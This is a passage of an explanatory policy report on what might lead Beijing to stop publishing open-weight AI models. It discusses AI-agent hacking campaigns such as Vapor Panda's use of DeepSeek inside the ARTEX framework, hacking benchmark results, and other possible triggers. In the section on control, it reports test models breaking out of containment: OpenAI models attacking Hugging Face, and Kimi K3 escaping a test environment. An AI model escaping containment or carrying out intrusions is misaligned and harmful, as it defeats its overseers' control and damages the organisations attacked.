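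- foreign ministries in Latin America and Asia, and an interior ministry in the Middle East;
- one European country's presidency, prime minister's office and foreign ministry, along with its defence and intelligence bodies;
- 19 American organisations in the pharmaceutical, semiconductor, defence, nuclear and financial sectors;
- telecommunications companies in the United States, Belgium and the Philippines.

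CrowdStrike confirmed that the group had been active inside nine organisations. It later told a news outlet that about 140 targets had been compromised, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), but that number includes cases in which the company has only moderate confidence.

The hackers ran DeepSeek inside ARTEX, a program that gives a language model hacking tools and divides an intrusion among several AI agents. A person chose the targets and stepped in at important decisions, while the model worked out the next commands. Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's work on hostile groups, said a human hacker typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. He later told Korean reporters that AI mainly makes existing kinds of attack faster and larger, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using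 AI tools*.

The evidence that the group used DeepSeek is fairly strong. The attackers' server intermittently exposed transcripts of the agents' work, and CrowdStrike recovered some of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike* (2026). CrowdStrike couldn't identify a second, commercial model that the group used. Bot Mutiny noted on 3 November that neither CrowdStrike's report nor an article about it on the news site BleepingComputer cited confirmation from a government or a victim.

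The published accounts don't give the version of DeepSeek or show how the group accessed it. Korea JoongAng Daily says the hackers may have saved money by running models on their own machines. If they ran DeepSeek that way, the company could not have cut them off. If they used its API, the company could have closed their account, and a ban on publishing weights would have made no difference.

### Why Chinese hackers favour DeepSeek

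The campaign fits a wider pattern. TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, found that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began giving routine work to AI, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. TeamT5's chief analyst, Charles Li, said the groups preferred DeepSeek because it was fairly powerful and did little to stop hacking. As of August, the firm had seen no incidents involving Kimi K3, which it thought was too expensive for hackers to run.

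Vapor Panda's token use helps explain why price matters. In one intrusion, its planning agents processed about 1.4 billion input tokens, which would cost $4,200 at the $3 per million that most hosts charged for K3. That is cheap for access to a foreign ministry, but using as many tokens on each of 200 targets would cost $840,000. A group that attacks many targets therefore has good reason to choose a cheaper model, even if a better one is available.

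Chinese hackers use American models too. TeamT5 found one group using Anthropic's Claude Code inside a Taiwanese technology company, and another security firm, CyCraft, found a Chinese seller of hacking software using ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank. Such groups would still have AI if Beijing withheld the weights of Chinese models. Withholding the weights would do even less to stop hackers who work for the Chinese state, because Beijing could give them the weights privately.

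### An attempt on Chinese servers

The known case closest to the event analysts worry about involves a hacker in the southern Chinese city of Zhuhai. Unit 42, the research arm of the American security company Palo Alto Networks, found the hacker's files after an AI agent accidentally exposed them online.

In a session on 7 May 2026, DeepSeek searched for exploitable weaknesses and chose a widely used business program as its target. A search engine for internet-connected machines listed 25,209 copies of the program in China. DeepSeek sampled about 100, probed roughly 40 and found three running vulnerable versions. Its attacks failed because the pages it needed required a login, but Unit 42 concluded that they had nearly succeeded. Unit 42 recovered no human instructions given after the initial task.

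The hacker had more success working manually, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems. Unit 42 says the confirmed victims were in three countries but names only Malaysia, where the hacker spent several days attacking a government body. Some of the other victims may have been Chinese, but DeepSeek didn't carry out those attacks.

This case gives Beijing little reason to restrict open weights, because the hacker used DeepSeek's own API. Better monitoring by the company might have stopped the session. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had blocked prohibited requests and it had already disabled an account it believed belonged to the same campaign.

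The lack of a confirmed success doesn't prove that none has occurred. American and Taiwanese security firms probably see much less of what happens on Chinese networks than on their own customers' systems. Chinese network operators must report serious incidents to the authorities within hours, so officials may know of attacks that outsiders don't.

Even the victim might not know which model an attacker had used. CrowdStrike and Unit 42 could identify DeepSeek because the attackers had exposed their own files, and TeamT5 says it can't always tell which model a group used. Downloaded weights make this harder, since the developer has no record of the requests. In Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China’s Nation-State Hacking Operations*, Dakota Cary of the security company SentinelOne describes Chinese open-weight models as "running well beyond anyone's oversight". An attack with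 downloaded weights would give officials the strongest case for stopping publication, but it would also be the hardest to trace to a model.

### Who lacks only a better model?

Webster doubts that Beijing would stop a model's release because of its hacking ability alone. He argues that a new open model adds to the danger only if an attacker wants to harm China, knows how to find and exploit weaknesses, has enough computing power, and has been held back by the lack of a better model. He is unsure whether such attackers exist.

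The US government doesn't fit the description, because it already has access to stronger models. Webster thinks China was very vulnerable to American spying and sabotage before language models existed, so AI mostly changes the form of that threat. He also expects Chinese defenders to use whatever tools they can get to protect the most important systems.

The Vapor Panda campaign exposes a weakness in this argument. The group had broken into foreign organisations for years without AI, but AI let it attack far more of them at once. Suppose a team can attack ten organisations by hand and succeeds at two. If AI lets it attack 200 with the same success rate, it breaks into 40 without learning any new skill. Counting only attacks by groups that a lack of AI had held back would miss the 38 additional victims.

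But Beijing can't undo that increase by withholding the next model, because DeepSeek's existing models are good enough for such campaigns and anyone who has downloaded their weights can keep them. ARTEX's developer withdrew the program in October because hackers were misusing it, but copies still circulate, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*.

AI doesn't automatically help defenders as much as attackers. Defenders must find a weakness and repair it on every system they run, while an attacker needs only one system they missed. In one Vapor Panda attack, the operator gave the agents access keys from a Greek government mail server, and Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that the keys had probably not changed since 2022. Meyers thinks organisations can still stop such attacks if they watch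 their systems around the clock. Large Chinese banks and ministries may manage that, but many smaller organisations probably can't.

### Criminals and lone hackers

In its explanation of the October draft, which IT之家 reprinted, the Commerce Ministry expresses concern about non-state groups and "malicious entities" obtaining AI attack tools. Criminals are more likely than American spies to meet Webster's conditions, because they have a motive to attack anyone who might pay, and most have no access to Mythos or to a large team of experts.

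Google's threat researchers have seen extortion gangs use the AI tool ARTEX in attacks since late August, according to iTnews. CrowdStrike thinks one person in China was probably behind separate ARTEX attacks on South Korean financial institutions.

Experts disagree about how much skill such attacks now require. Meyers considers Vapor Panda a sophisticated group that used AI to reach more targets. Rohit Nambiar of Google called the campaign a warning shot from "skids", slang for unskilled hackers who rely on other people's tools. If Nambiar is right, expertise is a weaker barrier than Webster assumes, and more people could threaten Chinese systems.

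It is less certain that the criminals used Chinese weights. ARTEX can use models from Anthropic, OpenAI and many other providers, and iTnews doesn't say which ones the extortion gangs or the South Korean attacker chose. Criminals may prefer a Chinese model because it is cheap and rarely refuses, but the ministry couldn't expect a publication ban to stop them unless it knew they depended on one.

A ban would cut off criminals who download the weights from future Chinese models, but those who pay for a Chinese API could keep using it unless the developer noticed them. The draft catalogue does not cover API access, so Beijing would need other rules for those customers.

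### Mythos-level ability in a published model

Webster asked on 17 August what Beijing would do if a future open model became as capable as Mythos. Eleven days later, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which nearly matched Mythos Preview on Anthropic's test of how well models turn software flaws into working attacks.

GLM-5.3 did less well in longer operations. It completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security research firm Irregular, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. That was Irregular's best result for an openly available model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, though the tests were not identical. GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks, so its safeguards would have given Chinese targets little protection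 even if nobody had altered the weights.

Beijing didn't stop the release of GLM-5.3 or the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro that followed. The best ExploitBench score among Chinese open-weight models rose from 24% in June to 75% in November, although different testers produced the figures. If officials had set a fixed limit on hacking ability, either these models were below it or officials didn't enforce it. It isn't clear that the October draft's thresholds for hacking technology would apply to general-purpose models.

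Webster's argument could explain this restraint, since nobody is publicly known to have used these models to do serious damage in China. Charles Li told Ding and Anderson that as Chinese models catch up with American ones in hacking, Beijing increasingly sees their abilities as strategic assets that need tighter export controls. On Webster's account, officials would act when they saw a threat they couldn't otherwise reduce, but if Li is right, they could stop a release without any attack because the model had become too valuable to give away.

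### Damage abroad

An attack outside China could still harm Chinese interests. Webster warns that if people blamed a Chinese model for a cyber catastrophe, China could face recriminations, justified or not, like those over the Covid pandemic.

Around the start of December, Michalis Bletsas, the head of Greece's cybersecurity authority, confirmed that a known Chinese group was behind an attack on the foreign ministry. Proto Thema's *Οι Κινέζοι χάκερ Vapor Panda πίσω από την κυνβερνοεπίθεση στο ΥΠΕΞ* linked the attack to Vapor Panda and mentioned DeepSeek in its headline. Bletsas never named the group, and the name came from leaks, according to a second Proto Thema article. The authorities said they had protected critical systems.

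The Greek coverage blamed Chinese spies first and mentioned DeepSeek as the tool they used. Beijing can't avoid that kind of blame by keeping weights private, because its own hackers would still have the models. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro six days after CrowdStrike's report, as it had promised before the report came out.

If criminals used a Chinese model to shut down foreign hospitals, Beijing could deny any part in the attack, but foreign governments could still ask why a Chinese company had published the model. The damage to Beijing would be greatest in countries where China promotes its models as a form of development aid. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, has already described AI-assisted attacks by Chinese-speaking hackers on educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. Help Net Security's account of Kaspersky's findings doesn't identify the model, so these attacks are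 not yet evidence that hackers are misusing Chinese open-weight models.

### How Beijing would probably respond

No official has said what an attack would lead to. The likely responses below are inferences from the October draft, the developers' recent precautions and Beijing's tolerance of earlier releases.

| Event | Probable response |
|---|---|
| Chinese state hackers use a Chinese model abroad | Little or no change to publication |
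| Criminals use published weights to cause serious damage abroad | Filtered training data, stronger safeguards and tests before release |
| A hacker attacks Chinese systems through a developer's API | Closer monitoring of customers and a criminal investigation |
| An attacker uses published weights to disrupt critical systems in China | A halt to the most advanced releases while officials review them |

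If criminals used a Chinese model in an attack abroad, Beijing would want to reassure foreign users and keep them. Filtering, which Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba have already adopted, would help it do both. Officials could require filtering for an automatic export licence. They might impose tighter controls if important partner governments began to ban Chinese models, because publishing the models would then bring China less influence.

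Serious damage inside China would put officials under more pressure to act quickly. The ministry could withhold licences under the draft catalogue or simply tell the few leading developers to wait. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told Webster that a major incident could well lead Beijing to stop the most advanced open releases, even if it still allowed others.

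Halting new releases would not remove the model used in the attack, so the benefit would depend on how much more dangerous the next model was. If the attackers had used an old, cheap model to break into unpatched systems, patching those systems would help more than blocking a new release. Officials might still block the release, because they could do that in a day, while patching would take months.

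## Other events that could change Beijing's decision

Analysts have suggested that several events besides a cyberattack on China might lead Beijing to stop its companies from publishing their best models. These range from sudden disasters, such as a weapon made with a model's help, to gradual changes, such as Chinese models improving or losing access to American markets. Chinese officials have begun to act on one concern, the loss of valuable technology to foreign companies. The evidence that the others would change policy is weaker.

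### A model that helps make a biological or chemical weapon

Webster thinks that a proof of concept could capture Chinese leaders' imaginations, even if it stayed in a laboratory and hurt nobody. A research team might use a published Chinese model to design a dangerous pathogen and show that it could not have done so without the model. Anyone who has downloaded the weights could attempt such an experiment, so Beijing would not control when or where it happened. Huang Li's proposal to ban publishing models that could help make such weapons would then have a real example to support it.

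Chinese rules cover this danger less well than hacking. The draft export catalogue has AI entries for malicious code and for finding security holes, but none for skill in biology or chemistry. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, warns that officials who can't reliably measure dangerous abilities will misjudge some models, and that an open model that passes a badly designed test will spread around the world. After a frightening demonstration, officials without a good test might simply block models above a certain size.

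Webster's main objection is that Beijing has milder options, such as compulsory filtering of training data. He leaves open whether these methods work well enough, because the outcome depends on whether Chinese officials believe they do. Filtering would probably work better for biology than it has for hacking, because few customers need detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses, whereas developers need to keep the programming skills that customers pay for. A laboratory demonstration would therefore probably lead to compulsory filtering first. Officials would find it much harder to defend further releases if people died in an outbreak that investigators traced to a model.

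### An AI system that escapes control

One serious accident of this kind has already happened without stopping a Chinese release. Hendrix (2026), in *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*, recounts that OpenAI was internally testing the hacking skills of models with reduced refusals when the models broke out and attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July 2026, the day Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Moonshot still published K3's weights eleven days later.

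The attack may even have helped the case for openness. As the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) points out, an American model had gone out of control and attacked an American company, while a Chinese open model helped with the defence. Hugging Face turned to the Chinese model after the safeguards on the American models it tried first misclassified the defenders as hackers.

K3 also escaped from a test environment, at the UK's AI Security Institute, but it didn't try to break into other companies' websites, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Moonshot still published K3's more capable successor in November.

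Kendra Schaefer said on Trivium China's podcast in July that a major security disaster could lead both Washington and Beijing to block any release without official approval. She considers Chinese regulators exceptionally risk-averse.

A ban on publishing weights would not have prevented either escape, because both happened while a developer or a government institute was testing the model. Better containment would have helped more, and China is already drafting a mandatory safety standard for AI agents. Officials would have a stronger reason to stop publication if a downloaded model began copying itself between computers and its user could not shut it down.

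### Waiting for the Americans to find the danger first

Beijing may feel able to wait for such a warning because, as Chinese experts told Webster, the Americans will probably meet new dangers first. As a "fast follower", China can see a danger in advance and block its next release. Officials could instead study how the Americans dealt with the danger, require a similar precaution and let the release go ahead.

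This plan works only if the Americans notice the danger and disclose it in time. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic discovered their models' attacks on outside organisations only days or weeks after they happened. The time left for Beijing to act is roughly:

warning time = gap between the models − time until the danger becomes public

If Chinese models are six months behind and the danger takes two months to become public, Beijing has four months to act. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the best closed models on Raschka's measure when Moonshot published it, so the same two-month delay would have left Beijing about four days.

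The wider gap in hacking skills and the unreleased American models may give Beijing more time, but only if the companies report what they find.

The gap has also surprised people who tried to predict it. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI*, a podcast recorded after K3 came out, says many people had expected China to need months, or more than a year, to match Mythos, but that a match might now be "around the corner". In April, the forecasting group Sentinel expected the first open model at that level around 15 December 2026, with a range of May 2026 to May 2028. In August, GLM-5.3 nearly matched an early version of Mythos on one hacking test.

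The argument has another weakness, which would remain even if the gap stopped shrinking. The leading American companies don't publish the weights of their best models. Beijing can learn from their experience what a powerful model can do, but not what happens when anyone can alter one. China leads in open models, as Webster told Hendrix, so the consequences of publishing a very powerful model's weights will probably appear first with a Chinese one. If a Chinese model also became the most capable overall, Beijing would have no warning from a more advanced American model.

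### A halt to only the most advanced releases

Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations told Hendrix that the American and Chinese governments would not agree on anything about open weights until a major incident forced them to. He imagined criminals letting a model such as K3 run by itself and harm people in both countries or disable infrastructure in China. Webster later took this to mean that Beijing might stop only the most advanced releases.

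A partial halt would suit Beijing because smaller models would keep bringing users and goodwill. The size and ranking tests in the October draft already give officials a way to separate the strongest models from the rest.

Smaller models keep improving, so if officials stopped only the largest models, a smaller one might have the same dangerous skill about a year later. Defenders could use that year to repair their systems, but officials would have to keep lowering the size limit to prevent the skill from spreading.

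Nguyen also said in July that he would not be surprised if more serious cases came to light within a few months. CrowdStrike's report on Vapor Panda followed in October, but Beijing did not halt releases in response.

### Use by dissidents in China

Webster thinks dissidents are unlikely to turn the Communist Party against open models by using them to get around censorship and organise a revolt, although people often suggest this will happen. To reach many people in China, a dissident has to use platforms that check identities and monitor posts. A model can write a thousand leaflets, but the authorities could probably still trace whoever tried to distribute them.

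Webster adds that Chinese models have some political restraint trained into their weights and that the best ones need very expensive hardware. These barriers are weaker, since a skilled user can retrain a model and smaller models are improving quickly. But his argument doesn't depend on them, because a dissident's main obstacle is reaching an audience. He argues that if discontent became too widespread for the police to contain, the Party would be in danger with or without AI.

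Webster doesn't cite a case of dissidents using an open model in this way. A successful campaign would weaken his argument, but officials might respond by tightening control of the platforms, which they already supervise closely.

### Loss of valuable methods to foreign rivals

Chinese officials have raised this concern themselves. According to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*, a summary of the Financial Times report from July, the limits the Commerce Ministry discussed would still have let foreigners use the models as a service. Customers of a service can't see how the developer built the model. Global Times later quoted Chinese analysts who said the October draft was needed to prevent an outflow of core technologies, because China now exports technology as well as importing it.

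Schaefer traces the concern to Meta's purchase of Manus, which showed regulators that they lacked tools for keeping advanced AI technology in China. She says regulators don't yet know how much technology a foreign company could extract from published weights. As ChinaTalk explains, the weights reveal a model's structure. A rival can study that structure, adapt the model or distil it.

On 27 July 2026, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce said that many American companies had already distilled Chinese models, but named no companies and gave no evidence (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, 2026). The spokesperson was responding to American accusations that Moonshot had distilled American models to make K3. Moonshot denied the accusations.

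The ministry didn't use its claim to argue for closing Chinese models. Moonshot published K3's weights the same day, and the ministry's statement cited nearly 200 American startups that wanted to keep their access to Chinese open models. Banning the publication of weights would not end distillation, because a rival can collect a model's answers through an API, and the October draft leaves API access open.

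DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, disputes that publication takes away his company's advantage. *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?* (He, 2026) explains his view that even after downloading a frontier model, a competitor still needs the equipment and engineering skill to run it well and cheaply. This is a good argument about small startups, but it is less convincing for the leading American companies, which have far more computing power than DeepSeek and could combine it with Chinese methods.

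This concern could lead to restrictions even without an accident or attack. Schaefer worries that officials will exaggerate the danger and ban the export of weights, which would destroy China's main advantage in the AI market. She sees a precedent in Beijing's handling of Nvidia's chips. When Washington allowed their sale, Beijing temporarily held back purchases to encourage self-sufficiency, although Chinese AI companies badly wanted the chips.

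### A Chinese model that overtakes American ones

Alex He argues that openness suits a country that is catching up, and that China's incentives might "shift from diffusion to protection" if it came close to leading in AI. In GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026), Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, says that an open developer benefits from improvements made by others, which particularly helps a company trying to catch or displace a leader.

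Leads on single tests have not so far prompted Beijing to restrict a model's release. In late 2024 DeepSeek's R1-Lite solved 52.5% of a set of advanced mathematics problems, compared with 44.6% for OpenAI's o1-preview, according to The Diplomat's *Is China Waking Up to the Dangers of AI* (2024). DeepSeek published the weights of the full R1 model two months later. K3 led the world in front-end coding when Moonshot published it.

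An overall lead would give Beijing much more to protect, but it may be some way off. State of AI, a yearly report on the field, predicted that a Chinese model would reach first place on LMArena, a ranking based on users' preferences. At the project's last update, Chinese models had reached only the top five. Sentinel gave a 73% chance that a Chinese model would reach the level of Anthropic's Fable by March 2027. Reaching that level would still leave China behind if American models kept improving. Cheung and Wang report that Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, said in January that the gap might not have narrowed at all.

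Some people expect China to keep its AI models open even if it takes the lead. Liang told investors that DeepSeek would probably keep its most advanced models open, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, based on leaked minutes of the investor meeting, finds that he seems to assume the same of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad abilities at or above human level. The dangers of such a system never came up during the four-hour meeting. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thinks openness has too many political advantages for the Party to abandon it, according to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*.

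Liang made this commitment while DeepSeek was behind, and he may not get to decide whether to keep it. Under the October draft, a new model that ranked among the world's ten best would need an export licence. Officials could then reconsider publication when a Chinese company had the most valuable technology to release.

### American bans and sanctions

Washington could also change Beijing's decision by making open models less rewarding to release. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported in July that the American government might ban the most advanced Chinese models. A year earlier, the US Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese AI companies on its Entity List, which restricts American business with the companies it names. Just Security reported that by August other ideas included using emergency powers, banning Chinese models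 from government systems and sending warning letters. If such measures drove away American users of open Chinese models, Beijing would lose less by stopping their release.

A US ban on Chinese models would be difficult to enforce. Webster told Hendrix that the Entity List mainly concerns exports to the listed companies, and that rules on foreign technology services might apply only to hosted models. Someone who had downloaded a model could still run it on their own computer. But large companies are more cautious, and Schaefer has heard the argument that Washington could deter them just by making Chinese models seem legally risky.

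American industry has resisted restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. A group of 179 AI companies, later joined by OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon, sent the government a letter asking it not to impose them. Anthropic, which didn't sign, opposes a blanket ban on open weights but wants measures to stop companies in authoritarian states from distilling American models.

Even an effective American ban would leave Chinese models with users elsewhere. Chinese models accounted for 41% of Hugging Face downloads in one year, according to Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, though many of those downloads may have been American. The models are also popular in developing countries (Fortune, 2026). A ban might make Beijing more determined to publish models, because Beijing could present China as the country that still shares its technology.

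Beijing could also withhold models in retaliation. In July the Commerce Ministry promised to take "all measures necessary" against actions that substantially harmed China's interests. But a company can't publish weights for everyone except Americans, so withholding them would also hurt the countries Beijing is courting. Limits on rare earth exports would be easier to aim at the United States. An American ban would therefore probably matter most if officials already wanted to close the models for another reason.

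### Forecasts of a clampdown

People have been predicting that Chinese companies would stop releasing their models openly almost since DeepSeek's R1 came out. In *Why China is suddenly flooding the market with powerful AI models*, a Financial Times commentary from March 2025, Yoon suggested that companies might eventually restrict access to protect their technology and earn more money, and that Beijing might have its own reasons to reconsider. Alibaba has since closed some of its best models, apparently for commercial reasons, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have continued to publish theirs.

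In July 2026, Webster told Hendrix that he "wouldn't bet on it going forever". After the October draft, Thorbecke concluded in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing was making clear it could cut off its open models, but was not doing so.

In July, Schaefer expected Beijing to let companies offer a new model online at once but to delay the release of its weights until the model had passed a security assessment or received a licence. She also named the technology export catalogue as a tool the Commerce Ministry might use, three months before the ministry used it. Moonshot and Z.ai have since published weights about two weeks after announcing a model, although they set those dates themselves.

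Schaefer was almost certain that the ministry would be slow to approve releases. It has often delayed export licences for rare earths, even when everyone involved wanted the sale, and it has no expertise in judging whether a model is safe. Chinese regulators stopped approving applications to export data because they had no clear definition of safe data and nobody wanted to be blamed for approving a serious risk. If the same thing happened with models, open releases could largely stop without an incident or a decision to end them. The quick registrations by DeepSeek and MiniMax are only limited evidence against this, because no official had to vouch for the models' safety.

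Chinese statements contain few firm conditions for closing models. The chair's statement from a meeting at the Shanghai AI conference, quoted in The Strategist, supported open source but asked governments to respect companies' "independent choices" on matters such as intellectual property. In 2025 Tang Jie described open and closed models as "two legs" that together develop the industry and protect national security. Moonshot has come closest to setting a condition, as it aims not to publish weights that would extend the frontier of hacking ability.

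Webster warns that the search for a trigger may rest on the mistaken assumption that China's leaders see the same threats as people who find its open releases puzzling. As a parallel, he recalls a professor who said American scholars kept asking when a richer China would become a democracy, and who compared this to waiting for Godot, the character in Samuel Beckett's play who never arrives.

This caution applies most clearly to the dissident scenario, which relies on outsiders' ideas of what the Party fears. It applies less to the loss of technology, because Chinese officials have raised that problem themselves.
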